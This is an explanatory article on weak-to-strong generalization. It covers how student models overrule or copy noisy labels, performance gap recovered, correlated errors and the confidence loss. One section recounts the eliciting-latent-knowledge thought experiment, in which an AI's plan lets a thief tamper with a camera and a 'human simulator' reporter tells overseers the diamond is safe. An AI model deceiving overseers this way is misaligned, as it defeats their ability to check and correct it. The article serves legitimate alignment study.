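# Whether a confident student model can overrule noisy human labels in training

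## What it means for a student to overrule its labels

Supervised learning trains a model on examples paired with answers, called labels. The labels often come from people, who make mistakes. Suppose an annotator reads two replies to a question about tax law and marks reply A as better, while the model being trained gives reply B a 70% probability of being better. Either the annotator or the model is wrong. Training has to resolve the disagreement using only the label, the model's current prediction and what the model has learned from other examples.

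The supervisor is whoever or whatever supplies the training labels, which may be one person, a group of annotators or another model. The student is the model that learns from those labels, and it is usually more capable than the supervisor. A label from an unreliable supervisor is a weak label. It can be hard (a definite choice of A) or soft (a probability, such as 80% for A). A clean label is one that somebody has checked well enough to treat as the truth. The student overrules a label when its final prediction for an example contradicts that example's label.

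### How training settles a dispute

Training usually works by minimising a loss, a number that measures how far the student's predictions lie from the labels. The standard choice is cross-entropy, which grows as the student puts less probability on the labelled answer. If $y$ is the label's probability for A (1 or 0 for a hard label) and $p$ is the student's, the loss on one example is

$$L = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right].$$

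In the tax example, the label is a hard A and the student gives A a probability p of only 0.3, so the loss is $-\log 0.3$, about 1.20. At $p = 0.9$ it would be about 0.11. With a soft label of 0.8, the loss is lowest at exactly $p = 0.8$, so it increases if the student is either more or less confident than its supervisor.

This formula gives no weight to the student's own opinion, and a label pulls harder the more firmly the student disagrees with it. The slope of the loss with respect to the student's log-odds for A is $p - y$, so a hard label for A pulls with a strength of 0.7 when the student gives A a probability of 0.3, and with a strength of 0.95 when the student gives it 0.05.

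Students overrule labels because the same parameters produce every prediction, so a student cannot adjust them for one example alone. Suppose 100 examples look alike to the student, and the correct label for all of them is A, but an annotator has marked 20 at random as B. The single prediction with the lowest total loss is the average label, which gives A a probability of $p = 0.8$. If the student has to choose one label, it chooses A every time, overruling all 20 mistakes without any particular reason to distrust them.

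This is random error, which nothing in the example predicts. Systematic error follows a pattern that the student can learn. Say the annotator chose B whenever B was the longer reply, and B was longer in 20 of the hundred pairs. The labels are still 80% accurate, but the student can see length, so the lowest loss now comes from predicting B on those 20 pairs and A on the other 80, and a student that finds the pattern reproduces every mistake.

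How closely a student imitates its labels depends partly on how long it trains. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI paper whose design most later experiments copy, points out that with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels should end in perfect imitation. Real students see limited data a few times, which leaves some room for disagreement. Training can also encourage disagreement deliberately, for instance with a confidence loss, which mixes the weak label with the student's own prediction rounded to a yes or no.

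### Counting the disputes

When there are only two possible labels, overruling raises accuracy if the student is right in more than half of the disputes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the student disputes 150 labels and is right on 100 of them. It corrects 100 errors, introduces 50 and repeats the other 100 wrong labels, so accuracy rises from 80% to 85%.

A student could reach that 85% by disputing only 50 labels and being right every time, or by disputing 350 and being right on 200. The second student would have overruled 150 correct labels, which matters a great deal if those 150 have something in common.

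It therefore helps to measure agreement too, which is the share of test examples on which student and supervisor give the same answer. A faultless student would agree with an 80% accurate supervisor 80% of the time. Any agreement above the supervisor's accuracy must come from shared mistakes. Burns and colleagues repeatedly found such excess agreement in their plain training runs, often by a noticeable margin.

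If a student and its labeller make independent errors, their accuracies determine how much to trust the student when they disagree. For example, suppose there are two possible labels, and the student is right 90% of the time and the labeller 80%. Only the student is right with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and only the labeller is right with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. They therefore disagree with probability 0.26, and the student is right in 0.18/0.26, or about 69%, of those cases.

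The multiplication is valid only if the student and the labeller make mistakes independently. The table keeps both accuracies fixed and compares that case with the extreme in which the labeller shares all of the student's mistakes.

| Per 1,000 examples | Independent errors | Student's errors all shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 800 |
| Only the student right | 180 | 100 |
| Only the labeller right | 80 | 0 |
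| Both wrong | 20 | 100 |
| Student right, when they disagree | 69% | 100% |
| Both right, when they agree | 97% | 89% |

Somewhat surprisingly, when the student shares errors with the labels, it looks better in the disagreements that remain, but its agreement with a label becomes less reliable. Agreement almost proves that a label is correct if the errors are independent. When they are shared, the student also agrees with a hundred wrong labels, which can't be found by checking disagreements.

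A second problem is that the student's accuracy depends partly on the labels, though the table holds it at 90%. If the student learns more of the labeller's mistakes, its accuracy falls towards 80% and it disagrees with the labels less often, until it has none left to overrule. Measuring the student's accuracy also requires clean labels.

Shared errors are common, at least among machines. An unusually clear example comes from *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), which examined two automated triage agents on 82,332 test cases. Each agent was wrong a little under 20% of the time, so if their errors were independent, both should have been wrong on 3.8% of cases. Both were wrong on 13.4%, about three and a half times as many, and 57.2% of the combined system's errors occurred where the agents agreed.

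Language models show the same tendency. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models from different companies, with no publicly stated link between them, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, and concluded that training one model on another's output may help less as models improve. Both papers compare models with each other, so they do not show how many errors a student shares with a human annotator.

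### Performance gap recovered

To judge a student one needs to know how well it could have done. Researchers therefore train the same model a second time, on clean labels, and call its performance the strong ceiling. Performance gap recovered, or PGR, places the student between its supervisor and that ceiling. Written out, as in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), it is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

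If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. When the ceiling is above the supervisor, any PGR above 0 is weak-to-strong generalization, meaning that a student trained only on a weaker supervisor's labels outperforms that supervisor.

PGR is unreliable when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small, because that gap is its denominator. On a test of 1,000 questions, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about one and a half percentage points from sampling alone. If the gap is 20 points, an error of that size in the student's score moves PGR by less than 0.08. If the supervisor is at 60% and the ceiling at 61%, the same error moves PGR by 1.5, enough to make a student that recovered none of the gap appear to exceed the ceiling. The ceiling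 and supervisor scores have errors too, and if the measured ceiling falls below the supervisor, the sign of PGR flips. A student at 61% with a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling at 59% gets a PGR of −1, even though it beat both.

Real supervisors sometimes outscore the ceiling. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) used Mistral-7B to supervise Llama3-8B, a model of about the same size. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, the supervisor scored 89.4% and the ceiling 89.1%. On a set of moral judgements, the supervisor led by almost three points. The paper omits PGR in both cases because it treats the measure as invalid there. On school mathematics problems, the ceiling was higher than the supervisor, but only by one point (12.6% against 11.6%).

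The ceiling is not a true upper limit either. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), one method for training reward models on weak labels beat the clean-label models by an average of 0.11 points on test data from the same source as the training data. PGR would exceed 1 there, but by too little to mean much.

Starting with a wide gap is a sensible precaution. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion partly for this reason. It also helps to report the three accuracies next to the ratio, because a ratio of 0.5 could mean half of a 20-point gap or half of a 2-point gap.

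### Learning from comparisons

The tax example involved judging which of two replies is better, the usual form of human feedback on chatbots. A reward model trained on such comparisons takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number, the reward. Developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it from the assumption that each item has a hidden positive strength and wins a comparison in proportion to its share of the two strengths. If the strength is $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward, the probability that a judge prefers A becomes

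$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the reward gap, $r_A - r_B$, matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The student in the tax example, with 70% on B, has a reward gap of about 0.85 in B's favour.

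Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is the earlier cross-entropy loss with the annotator's choice as a hard label. The loss on the tax example is again 1.20. When a weaker reward model is the supervisor, the sigmoid of its reward gap serves as a soft label. A reward model overrules a hard label when it gives the rejected response a higher reward than the chosen one.

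The Bradley-Terry model allows for some randomness in judges' choices. When two replies score close together, it predicts that judges will split, so a few stray choices do little harm. But it has no term for who the judge was. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects among the model's assumptions and adds that real data often violate these assumptions. If the annotators all favour longer replies, the loss falls when longer replies score higher, so the reward comes to include their preference for length.

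### A small model in the labeller's place

Alignment researchers worry about a future model whose work people can no longer check reliably. Nobody can test human supervision of such a model today, and nobody would have the clean labels needed to score it. Burns and colleagues replaced the human with a small model. They trained it on clean labels for one half of a dataset, took its predictions on the other half as weak labels, and trained a much larger model on those. Because they had clean labels for everything, they could measure the supervisor, the student and the ceiling. The setup also works for any pair of models and for many tasks, without waiting for human annotators.

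In the reward-modelling task, the "clean" labels were human comparisons collected for ChatGPT's reward models. A high PGR on that task would mean that the student had recovered those labellers' preferences, including any biases they shared.

Burns and colleagues state two reservations about applying their results to people. The first concerns pretraining, when a language model learns from a huge body of text before it is trained on a particular task. That text already contains human-level answers. It very probably includes simple science questions like those in one of their test sets, so weak labels may only be bringing out something the student has already read. Knowledge beyond the human level would not appear in that text in the same way, and could be harder to draw out.

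They tested this worry with images. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs to train students built on DINO, a family of vision models that had learned from pictures without labels. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of the test photographs. The larger student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 0.42. The smaller student was less accurate but had a higher PGR of 0.58, reaching 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%. So a student can outdo its supervisor without having seen the answers beforehand, at least in recognising objects, which is a quite different task from judging whether a long reply is honest.

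The other reservation is that students may imitate human mistakes more readily than a small model's. Today's students have had no special practice in predicting what a small model would get wrong, and in these experiments larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they will have learned from so much human writing. They could then easily copy a human annotator's mistakes, and plain training would reward them for it. Burns and colleagues accept that this may make their results look better than they would with human supervisors. Preference labels seem especially exposed, since a reward model could learn to copy the habits of its human judges.

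## Equally accurate labels with different kinds of error

A small model can match a human labeller's accuracy and still make quite different mistakes. This matters for every experiment that substitutes one for the other, because equally accurate labels can produce very different students. The simplest way to see this is to fix the number of errors and vary where they occur.

### Why random flips wash out

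Suppose an annotator flips each label with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the example. Let $q$ be the probability that A is the true label for examples of a certain kind. The annotator then writes A with probability

$$\tilde q = (1-\varepsilon)\,q + \varepsilon\,(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tilde q - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(q - \tfrac12\right).$$

As long as the flip rate is below one half, the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is positive, and the label that was more probable before the flips is still more probable after them. A flip rate of 30% shrinks the margin to 40% of its original size but doesn't change its sign. A student that learns these frequencies and picks the more probable label therefore makes the same choices it would have made without the noise. At a flip rate of one half, the labels carry no information, and above it, the student picks the label that was less probable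 before the flips.

In the earlier example of 100 near-identical items, all of them truly A, the student still answers A every time at a flip rate of 30%, because about 70 of the labels will be A. The chance that wrong labels outnumber right ones is about 1 in 110,000 with 100 items, but 16% with only five. This averaging works only if the student treats many examples as alike. A student that memorises examples one by one can still reproduce the flips it has seen. The averaging also takes more examples as the noise gets worse. At a flip rate of 45%, wrong labels outnumber right ones in about 13% of groups of 100.

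### The same thirty errors on long prompts

Now suppose 30 of the 100 items have long prompts, and the annotator mislabels all 30 and labels the other 70 correctly. The labels are still 70% accurate, but the flip rate on long prompts is 100%.

As with the annotator who favoured longer replies, training rewards the student for learning the pattern. A student that ignores length has an average loss of at least 0.61, while one that answers B on every long prompt can reduce its loss almost to zero. That student is only 70% accurate, though, while the one that ignores length would be right every time.

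So the error rate that matters is the one within each group that the student can distinguish from the others. In the table, the annotator always mislabels 30 of 100 items. All 30 errors fall at random among the long prompts, and only the number of long prompts changes. The student can see prompt length and picks the more common label in each group.

| Long prompts among 100 items | Share of long prompts mislabelled | Label accuracy | Student accuracy |
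|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| 75 | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| 50 | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| 30 | 100% | 70% | 70% |

With 50 long prompts, the student ends up less accurate than its labels. Averaging removes random errors, but here it removes correct labels, because most of the long prompts are labeled B. The student therefore answers B on all 50, including the 20 that the annotator labeled correctly.

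Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help, because they only add evidence for the wrong rule about length. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves a related result for its own statistical framework: brief training on biased weak labels does not yield a consistent estimator, meaning one that approaches the truth as data accumulate. Such patterns also occur outside constructed examples. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that weak supervisors and their data often carry biases tied to demographic factors or to how the data were collected.

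Even in very simple models, label accuracy alone is a poor guide to the student's error. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, constructed two cases in which the supervisors had the same average squared error of 5. The student's error was 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student could represent the supervisors' largest error.

### Mistakes that a student can copy exactly

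Burns and colleagues ran an early controlled version of this comparison in an appendix to their 2023 paper. They trained linear probes on SciQ, a set of science questions. A linear probe is a simple classifier fitted to the numbers, or features, that a language model computes internally as it reads a question, while the model itself stays fixed.

Each supervisor was a probe that could use only the first $k$ features. Its student could use those and more, so it could reproduce the supervisor perfectly by giving the extra features no weight. The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples with clean labels, then produced hard labels for another 13,000, and the students trained on those.

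The students barely improved on their supervisors. The students agreed with the supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right, so they had learned many of the supervisors' errors. Agreement stayed somewhat below 100%, probably because the data were finite and the fitting procedure lightly penalised large weights.

Burns and colleagues then replaced the supervisors' labels with clean labels, flipping enough of them at random to match the supervisors' accuracy. This time the students became substantially more accurate than their labels.

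A third experiment combined both kinds of error by randomly flipping varying numbers of the labels produced by the 300-feature supervisor. A student with access to all the features performed roughly as well as that supervisor had before the flipping, so it had removed the added noise but kept the supervisor's own mistakes.

By analogy, training on human labels should remove slips of attention but keep any misconception that the annotators share. But if people lose concentration on long or tedious items, their slips are not random and follow a pattern that a student can detect, as in the table above.

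### Six patterns of error in language tasks

The probes test a case where perfect imitation is possible by construction. Burns and colleagues also tested how error patterns affect ordinary language tasks. For each dataset, they took labels from a weak model, then made five alternative sets by flipping clean labels until the error rate matched the weak model's. Two of these sets used the ceiling model, the same model as the student but trained on clean labels.

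| Which labels are wrong | What a student must learn to copy them |
|---|---|
| Those the weak model got wrong | Where a smaller model fails |
| A random selection | Each exception separately |
| Those with the longest prompts | A cutoff in length |
| Those with the shortest prompts | A cutoff in length |
| Those on which the ceiling model was least sure | Which examples are hard for a model like itself |
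| Those the ceiling model got right most confidently | To give the wrong answer where the right one is most obvious |

The students' results varied widely even though every set of labels had the same accuracy, and so did the speed at which they learned the errors. With labels from a real weak model, students often generalised well at first and then picked up the weak model's mistakes. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, students learned them much faster. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training, because they learned the signal in the labels but not the mistakes.

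Of the two patterns based on the ceiling model, one places wrong labels where that model is unsure, so the student has little knowledge to counteract them. The other places them where the model is confidently correct. There the labels conflict most with the student's knowledge, and the cross-entropy gradient toward them is largest.

If students learn real supervisors' errors late, stopping early should help. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that stopping at the point of highest true accuracy gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than choosing the stopping point by performance on the weak labels. Finding the point of highest true accuracy requires clean labels, so the 15 points measure the damage late training does but can't be gained in practice. If the errors follow an easy pattern, such as prompt length, the student may learn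 them so early that there is hardly any good time to stop.

Burns and colleagues warn that it is trivial to choose label errors from which students generalise well. Random noise is the obvious choice, but it is very unlike the errors that human supervisors would make. A high PGR on randomly corrupted labels is therefore weak evidence about training on human judgements.

### Writing the label into the prompt

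In all of these experiments, a student had to work out where its supervisor went wrong in order to imitate it. Burns and colleagues also tried making this unnecessary. They added a sentence to every prompt that gave the weak label as the writer's opinion ("correct" or "incorrect") and asked what the model thought, so the student could imitate its supervisor by repeating one word.

| Training | Mean PGR, original tasks | Mean PGR, weak label in the prompt |
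|---|---|---|
| Plain | About 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| With the confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

Plain training recovered essentially nothing. The confidence loss made real gains on several tasks, but its mean of 0.046 is hard to tell from zero because the spread around it is more than twice as large.

A likely reason for the collapse is that the student learns to copy the weak labels almost immediately. Once its predictions match those labels, rewarding confidence in its predictions can't make it disagree with the labels. If this explanation is right, the 0.8 on the original tasks depended on the small supervisors' mistakes being hard to copy.

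This test is extreme because the student is given the annotator's verdict along with the question. A student that learns from human labels normally has to predict the verdict from the question alone, which may be easy or hard. The experiment shows only what happens when that prediction is as easy as possible.

More recent models can follow a stated opinion even when no training label rewards them for it. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. They added a line attributing one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. Most of the methods for extracting the model's judgement lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Changing the punctuation or tense of one solution did much less harm, with most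 methods staying within 5 points for punctuation and 2 for tense.

Canavan and colleagues found the same tendency with political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the students discussed here. Still, the results suggest that a student's "own" prediction may already depend on what somebody in the prompt believes.

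### Learning what the human would say

The label-in-prompt test crudely models an older worry in alignment research. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video still looked fine. The prediction model must represent the tampering somewhere to predict the video correctly.

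The obvious remedy is to train a reporter, an extra component that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People label its training examples, using scenes simple enough for them to understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could come out of this training:

- The direct translator takes what the prediction model has worked out about the vault and puts it into human terms.
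- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator both answer correctly on scenes that people understand. When the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the direct translator reports it, but the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

Suppose people mislabel 50 of 10,000 training scenes in a predictable way. The direct translator contradicts those 50 labels and incurs a loss on each, while a perfect human simulator matches all 10,000. Training on the labels therefore favors the simulator, and even one predictable mistake would be enough. If the errors were random, the simulator would have no such advantage, because it couldn't predict them either.

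Even with every mistake removed from the training set, the labels give no reason to prefer either reporter, because both give the same answers on that set and so have the same loss. Christiano and colleagues spend most of their report on this version of the problem, in which the human labels are perfect but cover only the scenes people can judge.

They look for a single plausible case in which a training strategy fails, so they make no claim about how often a real model would become a human simulator. The practical question is whether simulating the labeller or reporting the truth is easier to learn. Simulating a labeller also takes effort, and a student with limited data may learn to report the truth first. This seems to have happened when large models learned from small ones, since the larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. Writing the label into the prompt made simulating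 the supervisor easier to learn than reporting the truth.

Where human labellers fall between those cases is an open question, but their mistakes can be systematic. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), five annotators judged which of two blog posts a man had written, and their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test set. Labels like these could easily teach a student a rule that is wrong much of the time.

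### When student and supervisor already agree

A student may also share some of its supervisor's mistakes before it has seen a single label. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measured this initial similarity and compared it with what the student later gained. The measure asks how far two models agree beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}.$$

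Expected agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their errors were independent. For the 90% accurate student and 80% accurate labeller in the earlier table, it is 0.74, so $\kappa$ is 0 if they agree 74% of the time. If the labeller shares all the student's errors, they agree 90% of the time and $\kappa$ is (0.90 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or about 0.62. The full version of $\kappa$ uses the models' probabilities instead of their final answers.

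The experiment paired four supervisors of one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion on 15 language tasks, and trained the students with the confidence loss. Students improved more on tasks where they had initially been less similar to their supervisors (correlation −0.85). Much of this relationship reflected differences in accuracy. After controlling for the accuracy gap between student and supervisor, the correlation weakened to −0.35, which is statistically reliable but accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation. According to the paper, neither correlation establishes that similarity causes the smaller gains. Establishing that would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

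Students began with an average accuracy of 75.1%, below their supervisors' 79.2%, so they had something to learn from them. After training they reached 82.5%, against a ceiling of 86.3%, which gives a PGR of about 0.46.

The results are more revealing on test examples where only the supervisor or only the ceiling model was right. Where only the ceiling model was right, the trained students gave the correct answer 71.9% of the time, so they overruled most of the supervisor's mistakes. Where only the supervisor was right, the students were correct just 42.2% of the time and contradicted the supervisor the other 57.8%. A student that gave the right answer whenever either the supervisor or the ceiling model did would have reached 89.2% accuracy, almost three points above the ceiling model.

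Dissimilar supervisors are therefore useful, but they may be hard to find among language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models on one public leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a legal question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

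Using several models as supervisors does not necessarily solve the problem. A majority vote relies on errors averaging out, as with the 100 near-identical items, so it fails in the same way when the models share errors. On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select it.

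People's errors seem to be less correlated with each other than models' errors are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of three leading companies' models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. Neither figure measures how similar a model's errors are to a person's. If a model's errors are less similar to a person's than to another model's, a student might gain more from a human labeller than from a small model of equal accuracy.

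But a student that starts out unlike its labeller can still learn the labeller's mistakes. For example, a student may have no initial tendency to fail on long prompts, yet it can quickly learn to do so from an annotator who does. The student benefits from the initial difference only if it starts without the labeller's mistakes and those mistakes are hard for it to learn.

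## A confidence term in language classification

Training with plain cross-entropy tends to erase any advantage a student has over its supervisor, because it penalizes the student most where the student most confidently disagrees with the label. The confidence loss that Burns and colleagues proposed in 2023 reduces this effect by mixing the student's own current answer into the label.

### The loss in two forms

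Take a yes-or-no question. Let $w$ be the weak label's probability for "yes", $p$ the student's probability, and $h$ the student's hardened prediction, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Write $\mathrm{CE}(y,p)$ for the cross-entropy between a target $y$ and the prediction $p$. The confidence loss adds two such terms:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(w,p) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(h,p).$$

The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 this is plain training, and at 1 the weak label would have no influence. Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, the two terms combine into one:

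$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big((1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha h,\; p\big).$$

So the confidence loss amounts to ordinary training on an edited label. When $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, a student that answers "yes" trains towards a probability of 0.65. The edited label changes whenever the student changes its answer, because $h$ changes too.

Rounding the prediction matters more than one might expect. Suppose the target contained $p$ itself, held fixed during the update. The slope of the loss, prediction minus target, would then be

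$$p - \left[(1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha p\right] = (1-\alpha)(p - w).$$

That is the plain slope times a constant, so the student would move towards the weak label more slowly but end up in the same place. Only using the rounded prediction changes where the student ends up.

### One training step

Burns and colleagues trained on batches of 32 examples, but the table shows a batch of four, with $\alpha = 0.5$. The pull is the target minus the prediction, so training lowers the student's probability for "yes" when the pull is negative.

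| Student's $p$ | Weak label $w$ | Hardened $h$ | Mixed target | Pull in plain training | Pull with the confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.65 | −0.62 | −0.27 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.90 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| 0.62 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.275 | −0.07 | −0.345 |
| 0.15 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | +0.25 | +0.05 |

The student first computes $p$ for every example in the batch. The training code then sets a threshold that exactly half of the batch exceeds, which here could be any value from 0.62 up to just under 0.70. Examples above the threshold get $h = 1$ and the rest get $h = 0$. The code mixes $h$ with $w$, takes a gradient step towards the result, and repeats the procedure on the next batch with the updated student.

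Where the student gave 0.92 against a label of 0.30, the pull towards the label shrinks by more than half and the target still favours the student's answer. In the row with 0.62, both student and supervisor lean slightly towards "yes", yet the threshold turns the student's answer into a "no" because the student rates two other examples in the batch as more likely to be "yes". Using this threshold amounts to assuming that half of the correct answers are "yes". Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets, so the assumption was right on average.

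They also introduced $\alpha$ gradually, raising it in a straight line from 0 to its final value over the first 20% of training. In a run of $S$ steps, its value at step $s$ is

$$\alpha_s = \alpha_{\max}\cdot\min\left(1,\ \frac{s}{0.2\,S}\right),$$

with $\alpha_{\max}$ set to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for all others. In a run of 1,000 steps, a large student would reach 0.375 at step 100 and 0.75 at step 200. A gradual start makes sense because a student that has hardly begun the task has few answers worth defending.

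### How much weight the student needs

Suppose the weak label leans towards "no", so $w$ is below one half, and the student answers "yes". The student's answer outweighs the label when the mixed target exceeds one half:

$$(1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha > \tfrac12 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \alpha > \frac{\tfrac12 - w}{1 - w}.$$

| Weak label for "yes" | $\alpha$ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.09 |
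| 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 0 (a hard "no") | 0.50 |

At the usual setting of 0.5, the student's "yes" outweighs every soft label but only ties with a hard "no". At 0.75 it outweighs hard labels too. This difference matters for human supervision because Burns and colleagues used soft labels on these tasks, whereas a person who clicks one answer supplies a hard label. A group of annotators could supply soft labels, for example 0.3 when three of ten choose "yes".

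Once $\alpha$ passes the value in the table, the same label can lead to two different outcomes. Take $w = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, with the threshold fixed at one half. A student that currently answers "yes" has a target of 0.65, while one that answers "no" has a target of 0.15. Each settles at its target and keeps its answer. The loss does not account for whether that answer is correct, so the outcome depends on which way the student leaned when $\alpha$ became large enough. For this label, that happens after about 11% of training if the final $\alpha$ is 0.5.

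This calculation treats each example alone. In a real model, examples share parameters, so a student can overrule labels even at $\alpha = 0$, as it does when it averages away random label flips. Updates from similar examples can also push the student toward "no" on an example whose target is above one half.

### Older versions of the idea

Burns and colleagues relate their loss to several older methods for learning from scarce or faulty labels. In 2004, Grandvalet and Bengio proposed entropy minimization for partly labelled datasets. Their method penalises the model for being unsure about the unlabelled examples. Lee's pseudo-labels (2013) have a similar effect. The model trains on its most probable answer for an unlabelled example as if it were the true label.

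Reed and colleagues applied the idea in 2014 to examples whose labels may be wrong. Their method, called bootstrapping, trains on a mixture of the given label and the model's own prediction, which is also how the second form of the confidence loss works. The link to entropy is close too. If the prediction in the target stays unrounded, and training can change it there as well, the added term becomes the student's entropy:

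$$\mathrm{CE}(p,p) = -\left[\,p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)\,\right].$$

This is largest at $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero as the student becomes certain of either answer.

The newer problem is harder than Grandvalet and Bengio's because the student has only weak labels. In their setting, some examples have reliable labels, which limit how far the model can drift while it reinforces its own guesses. Without reliable labels, the student has only what it learned in pretraining to limit that drift.

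### Results on 22 tasks

The main test used 22 language datasets covering ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects, all converted to yes-or-no questions. The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets, the student came close to the strong ceiling even with the smallest supervisors.

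Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than without it. The loss also failed to help, or did harm, on some datasets where the gap between supervisor and student was small, and on some where larger models did worse even with clean labels. This fits the arithmetic above, because the confidence loss preserves the student's answers whether they are right or wrong, so it should help only when the student is right in most of its disagreements with the labels.

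Burns and colleagues tuned the method on smaller models and eight of the datasets, and held back GPT-4 and most of the other datasets until later, so they probably did not simply fit the settings to the tasks with the best results. However, they checked results against clean labels many times during development.

The confidence loss also reduced agreement between student and supervisor, mainly on questions that the supervisor got wrong. In a few cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the labels it had trained on. For example, a supervisor might be right on 70 questions out of 100. If the student corrects 20 of the 30 mistakes but gets 5 of the other questions wrong, it is right on 85 questions and agrees with the supervisor on 75.

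The confidence loss also reduced overfitting to the weak labels. In plain training with a large gap between the models, this overfitting often begins before the student has seen every example once, too early for the student to be memorising individual examples. When the gap was large, using clean labels instead of weak ones to choose when to stop raised PGR by about 15 points. With the confidence loss, that advantage shrank to roughly 5 points, which reduced the need for clean labels during training.

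Burns and colleagues also tried stronger weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to discourage overfitting, and limited training to small, restricted changes to the model. None of these methods gave a significant improvement over plain training, and neither did an existing loss designed for noisy labels. The team did not fully tune these alternatives, so the comparison somewhat favours the confidence loss. Still, it suggests that restricting the student's training is less useful than giving weight to its own answers.

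In a further experiment on seven of the tasks, Burns and colleagues put five examples with clean labels in the prompt and did no training. For the largest models, this was competitive with fine-tuning on clean labels on many tasks. Those models evidently knew most of what the tasks required, and protecting a student's answers should work best when that is true. When the prompt contained weak labels instead, the largest students matched or beat plain fine-tuning on weak labels, but fine-tuning with the confidence loss was generally better still.

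### When the answers are unbalanced

The rule that half of each batch must be "yes" causes errors when the classes are uneven. Suppose only 3 examples in a batch of 32 are truly "yes". The threshold still marks 16 as "yes", so at least 13 of the hardened predictions are wrong, even if the student ranks all the examples perfectly. At $\alpha = 0.75$, those errors outweigh even correct hard labels.

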